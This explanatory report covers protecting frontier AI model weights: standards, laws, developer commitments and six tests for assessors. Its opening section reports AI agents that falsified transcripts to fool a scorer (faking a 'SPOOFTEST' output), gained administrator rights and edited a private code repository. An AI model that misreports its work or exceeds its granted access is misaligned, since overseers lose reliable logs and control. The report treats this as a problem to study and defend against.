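The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had succeeded in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

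OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts agree if OpenAI means that no agent edited the stored log afterwards. Wijk and colleagues did not find a successful edit of that kind either. But the transcripts OpenAI gave them contained false outputs, so it would be a mistake to read OpenAI's statement as meaning that the logs were accurate.

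A hash chain would have protected the false entry "SPOOFTEST" just as it would any other entry. To catch this kind of falsification, the developer needs to compare the log with a second record from a place the agent cannot reach, such as the host computer or the network. Some agents found that they could edit or delete log files inside their own containers, but correctly judged that these were not the authoritative copies. This is a good reason to send logs elsewhere as they are written.

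The message board had weaker protection. OpenAI copied it on July 20, but agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held it by July 19. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone altered the messages, but cannot rule it out. Sending a hash of the board to an outside party every hour from July 8 onward would have made it possible to check nearly all the messages for alteration.

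### Whether anyone altered the stored models

In its first notice, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and had verified that its software images and published packages were clean. According to noze, the images and packages matched their expected hashes. A hash match is better evidence than a lack of suspicious log entries, which is only as reliable as the logs. According to the later timeline, as quoted by Schneier, the agents reached five datasets connected with their test, and the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models or datasets. Users who had recorded a model's hash before July could check for themselves whether that model had changed.

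noze reports that a review of Hugging Face's source code found no unauthorised changes or branches. But OpenAI reports that its agents modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change, and that the branch was deleted without reaching any released software. The review probably describes the code as it stood after the deletion.

OpenAI moved the checkpoints of the research model behind most of the attack to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing their encryption keys. On July 29, six days after reporting that the model family was shut down, it found another checkpoint still in use. New keys and fewer copies protect against theft, but they do not show whether the weights have changed. OpenAI does not report checking the weights against earlier hashes, which would have been sensible after agents had gained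 administrator rights in its research systems.

The lockdown also kept investigators from running the model. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to have complete transcripts and to be able to reproduce an incident with the models involved. A developer can allow for this by keeping one hashed copy of the checkpoint, encrypted with a separate key, which two people can release to an isolated machine for the investigation.

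## What standards and rules require, and how to show it is met

AI laws require developers to protect their weights but mostly let them choose how. A growing number of voluntary documents describe methods, though several are still drafts. A developer that follows one of these documents closely still has to show that its protections work.

### Control lists and how binding they are

Many of the recent lists build on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Its controls often contain blanks for each organisation to fill, and an overlay fills them for a particular use. For example, the catalogue calls for protected storage for cryptographic keys but leaves the type of storage open. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues fills this blank with a hardware-protected key store, but it leaves other blanks open. The catalogue also requires tests of whether someone could smuggle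 data out, and lets the organisation choose how often to run them. The draft sets no frequency, so a developer could comply by testing once every ten years.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) is probably the most practical list for a developer starting now. It adapts 262 controls from the NIST catalogue to stop organised criminals and insiders, and addresses 31 methods of attack that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that developers can add them gradually over six to 12 months.

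The SL5 draft, which Thiergart and colleagues updated in June 2026, is still version 0.1. It has only 43 controls but is much stricter. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and assumes that the developer will also meet most of an existing high-security baseline.

NIST has not finished an overlay for developers of large models. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses, including one for AI developers, and includes model weights among the components to protect. The latest text is a January 2026 outline about predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. NIST renamed the project in October, after an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but did not change the documents it had already issued.

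In NIST's July draft on AI data centres, Guo and Tomlinson conclude that the field lacks established standards. They recommend recording who used each model and version, and requiring a person to approve a model before it goes into service, but they give no list of controls. The draft is voluntary, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that such documents can become binding through contracts, as SP 800-53 did for US government contractors. NIST may extend its log management guidance to cover events in a model's life and evidence of its origin, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

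Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes a specification from ETSI, a European standards organisation. The specification includes separate keys for each customer, decryption tied to particular hardware, and protection of logs from alteration or deletion. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers 18 areas of control.

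Developers who sign the security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to encrypt unreleased weights in transport and storage with at least 256-bit security. They also agree to keep the keys in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM, a security chip in a server), decrypt weights only for legitimate use and only into temporary memory, and keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy. They may use other measures that achieve the same aims.

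An assessor should read reported key sizes carefully, because a disk tool may report two 128-bit keys as one 256-bit XTS key, which gives only 128-bit security. A key that exists only in one server's TPM is lost when that server fails, so it cannot be the sole key to a checkpoint that other machines must restore. In their 2024 guidance, US and allied agencies recommend keeping keys in an HSM, which suits wrapping keys better than a TPM does. The TPM can then help identify the machine requesting a data key.

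| Document | Encryption and keys | Integrity and logs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels, 2024 | Encryption in storage and transit; few, centralised copies | Analyses theft only | Research report |
| US and allied guidance, 2024 | Encrypted weights, outputs and logs; keys in an HSM | Hashes and signatures for model files; logs of inputs and outputs | Advice |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | 256-bit security; keys in a TPM | Register of all copies; alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Voluntary, but helps show compliance with the AI Act |
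| SL5 draft, 2026 | Hardware key stores; two people approve critical operations on weights or their keys | Only tested and signed code runs where it can reach weights | Draft |
| ETSI specification, 2026 | Separate keys for each customer; hardware-bound decryption | Integrity checks; logs protected from alteration and deletion | Voluntary unless a contract requires it |
| NIST's data centre draft, 2026 | Hardware protection for keys; confidential computing | Logs of requests, answers and access to models | Voluntary draft |

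### Laws that cover weights

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that sign the code of practice can use it to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

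California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer with weak security might comply by describing it accurately. Developers must report a theft of weights only if it causes death or injury, so a quiet theft by a foreign state would probably go unreported.

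Illinois appears to require more than publishing a plan. Nee writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act requires large frontier developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, although courts or regulators will have to decide which safeguards are enough.

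Intermediate checkpoints contain unreleased weights even if the developer later publishes the finished model. A developer of open models may therefore have to protect these checkpoints under the California law.

### What developers say they do

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put more than 100 security controls in place under a standard it calls ASL-3. Two people had to approve access to weights, staff computers could run only approved software, and the company had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held weights. The standard was meant to stop most attackers, but it did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable states.

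OpenAI described similar measures for its research systems in June 2024. It required more than one person to approve access to the storage for research weights, connected to that storage through private links to reduce exposure to the internet, and restricted outgoing traffic.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended protection close to RAND's SL2 for models that could substantially help people cause mass harm with biological or chemical weapons, and close to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations are for future models and do not establish which level the company has reached. xAI, by contrast, said in August 2025 that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information.

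All these statements predate the break-ins of 2026, so they may not describe current practice. There is little public evidence of outside checks. Anthropic and OpenAI both have ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, for which outside auditors examine a company's security. But companies normally show the full SOC 2 report only to customers, and the audit covers only the systems the company chooses to include.

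These audits also rest on standards that suit AI training poorly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined ISO 27001, SOC 2 and several NIST documents, and found that none was designed for it. They do not sufficiently cover checkpoint integrity or access, and they depend on security tools inspecting traffic at points that do not exist in the networks between accelerators. A company can therefore pass a thorough audit that never tests how it stores its checkpoints.

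OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse it. The contributions are not evidence that either company meets the draft's requirements.

### Six tests for an assessor

NIST's method for assessing controls combines evidence from documents, interviews and tests. Tests matter most here because documents and interviews can describe a protection that someone has since switched off.

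The assessor should choose which checkpoints and machines to test, and when. The tests should run on the production systems, using a small test model wherever a mistake could damage a real one. Before each test in which the system should refuse a request, the assessor should confirm that a legitimate version of the same request succeeds, because otherwise a network fault could be mistaken for a correct refusal.

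1. Trace a checkpoint from save to deletion. The assessor picks one of the half-hourly saves as the training program writes it. The example schedule deletes it about three hours later, so an assessor can follow most of its life in an afternoon. The assessor matches its hashes, data key, copies and key requests, and tries to recover it once the last backup should have expired.
2. Try to read the checkpoint as a storage administrator. With a real administrator's account, the assessor downloads the encrypted file and its wrapped key and asks the key service to unwrap the key. The assessor then tries to give the account permission to use the key.
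3. Alter one byte and try to load the file. The change should shift a single weight by less than 1%, so that the model would still seem to work. The assessor makes the change once in the ciphertext, and once in plaintext that someone with the data key then encrypts again.
4. Revoke a machine and request a key. A test server first obtains a key normally. The assessor then revokes its approval, restarts it, and asks both the main key broker and its backup for the key.
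5. Restore from a backup after key rotation. The assessor picks a backup from before the last change of wrapping key, restores it on an isolated machine, and continues training for a few steps.
6. Delete a log entry. The assessor makes a key request at a noted time and deletes the resulting entry with the log administrator's account. In a test copy of the log, the assessor also cuts off the last hour.

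| Test | Evidence of a pass | Usual false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The key log, inventory and storage records agree, and every attempt at recovery fails | The inventory lists the checkpoint as deleted, but an evaluation server still has a copy |
| Storage administrator | The file downloads as ciphertext, and the key service refuses and records the request | The storage system refuses the download, which tests only a permission that the administrator can change |
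| Altered byte | The production loader stops before it uses any weights and identifies the damaged part | A separate checking tool finds the change, but the production loader never runs that tool |
| Revoked machine | Both brokers refuse and record the revocation as the reason | The request fails for another reason, such as an expired network certificate |
| Restored backup | The tensor hashes match the signed record, and training resumes | The machine uses a data key left in its memory, or the backup dates from after the rotation |
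| Deleted log entry | A checker outside the administrator's control reports the gap, and a locked copy still has the entry | The log viewer refuses the deletion, but the administrator can edit the file underneath |

The trace should start from the key service's log, because copies that nobody listed won't appear in an inventory. The example run should create 48 data keys a day, so if the log shows 51, the developer needs to explain the extra three.

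Tracing one checkpoint reveals little about the other 4,319. If 5% of them have forgotten copies, tracing one at random has a 5% chance of finding such a copy, and tracing 59 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Software can compare the records of every checkpoint, so the assessor has to trace only a few by hand.

An assessor can test the authentication tag by altering the ciphertext, and the signed hashes by altering the plaintext and encrypting it again. Many assessors would run only the first test, which doesn't cover tampering by an insider who can re-encrypt the file. They should also avoid altering the file's header, because damage there can crash any loader, and the crash can be mistaken for a successful integrity check.

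A running server can keep its key after revocation, so the assessor should leave a second test server on and record when it loses access. If it never loses access, the developer can revoke a machine's access only by switching the machine off.

The assessor should time how long a person takes to respond to each alarm. In the October cases that Wiz traced, thieves tested stolen keys within 30 minutes, so an alarm that staff read the next morning gives little protection.

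None of these tests requires the assessor to take weights or keys away. The evidence consists of log entries, timestamps and hashes, which the developer should still treat as confidential. This partly addresses the common worry that each outside examiner is another person an attacker could bribe or impersonate.

### Whether control lists produce security

A shared list of controls gives companies, customers and regulators a common basis for comparison. The Foundation for American Innovation says that without one, AI developers must either treat their systems like ordinary data centres or invent their own controls, which outsiders cannot easily assess. A list also helps a team remember dull but important matters, such as old backups.

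Critics object that a company can satisfy every item and still be easy to steal from. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* asks for hardware-based encryption of stored weights. In another control, RAND advises developers to "Encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel only." A developer could meet both controls with self-encrypting drives and a list of authorised staff, but these would not stop an intruder with a stolen password. Some critics go further and argue that even a perfectly enforced policy fails against an attack its writers did not foresee.

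Defenders of such lists reply that the result depends on how a list is enforced. RAND studied compliance in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries and interviewed experts from government, industry and cybersecurity. It identified four elements, including leadership, that are critical if compliance systems are to improve security as well as compliance. Those industries are a useful but imperfect precedent, because model weights, unlike a reactor, can be copied over a network.

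Traditional audits also examine a system at only one moment, while AI systems change constantly. Guo and Tomlinson note this weakness and call for automated records at every point where the system handles data. Running the altered-byte and storage-administrator tests after each major software change would address the problem more directly.

The critics are right about vaguely worded controls, but better wording can fix much of the problem. Instead of naming an activity, such as "Encrypt model weights", a control can state a result that an assessor can try to disprove, such as "A storage administrator cannot read any checkpoint". Lists are good for finding what a developer has forgotten, but attempts to break in are better for judging what it has built. The claim about unforeseen attacks still stands, since an assessor can only try attacks that somebody has thought of. That is a reason to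 add independent barriers, such as a cap on outgoing data, and to let some testers work without a script.

People also disagree about who should do the checking. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (National Law Review) describes ten voluntary practices that NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026 for incidents in which AI agents act without instructions. The practices include independent external auditors and identify copying weights as a particular concern. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes permanent examiners inside the companies, like those who oversee large banks and nuclear plants. Under this proposal, federal agencies would publish hazard levels and the safeguards for each within six months. The six-month deadline looks optimistic, because NIST published the concept for its overlays in August 2025 and had only an outline 14 months later.

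### The cost to research speed

Strict security slows some research considerably. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding on machines with direct access to the most sensitive weights, and requires developers to test and sign all code before it runs there. A researcher who needs ten attempts to fix a program would finish in under an hour if each took five minutes, but would need a full working week if each had to wait four hours for approval. A company that accepts such delays may fall behind rivals that don't.

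The rule would also seriously hinder safety research on models' internal workings, because that research requires direct access to the weights, not just the ability to prompt the model.

Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the disruption to research by confining the strictest rules to small enclosed networks. Researchers elsewhere could still use the models through an interface and run unreviewed experiments in restricted environments. This helps most if few projects need direct access to the weights. A developer would have to count those projects before it could estimate the disruption, and the proportion of projects that need such access probably differs widely between teams.

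Much of the protection against ordinary criminals slows research far less than SL5 rules do. Encrypting the example checkpoint takes about 1.4 seconds when the work is spread over 1,000 machines, and automated signing need not delay experiments. Dual approval for deleting a wrapping key affects a few operations a year. Slower research is therefore a weak reason to skip the basic measures, but a much stronger reason not to apply SL5 rules to every model.

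Security can also protect a company's lead. A rival that steals the final weights avoids the 90 days of the example run and much of the research before it. But a theft can also harm the public, so the company that pays for security does not receive all the benefit. Google DeepMind's framework adds that one developer's precautions do less good if others with similar models do not take equivalent ones. Both points support common rules, which would impose the same delays on every competitor in a country, though not on foreign ones.

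*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the US government should treat the security of leading AI companies as a national responsibility rather than a business decision for the companies. This would make sense for attacks by foreign states, which few companies can resist alone. But it could also bring government vetting and secrecy into research that now depends on hiring internationally and sharing results.

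The SL5 Task Force proposes preparing the slow parts early, so that a developer could activate full SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. This postpones most of the daily inconvenience, but the developer would still have to pay for suitable buildings and influence chip designs years before it knew whether it needed them. It would also have to decide to activate the protection at least six months before it had a model that needed it, when it might not yet know what that model could do.
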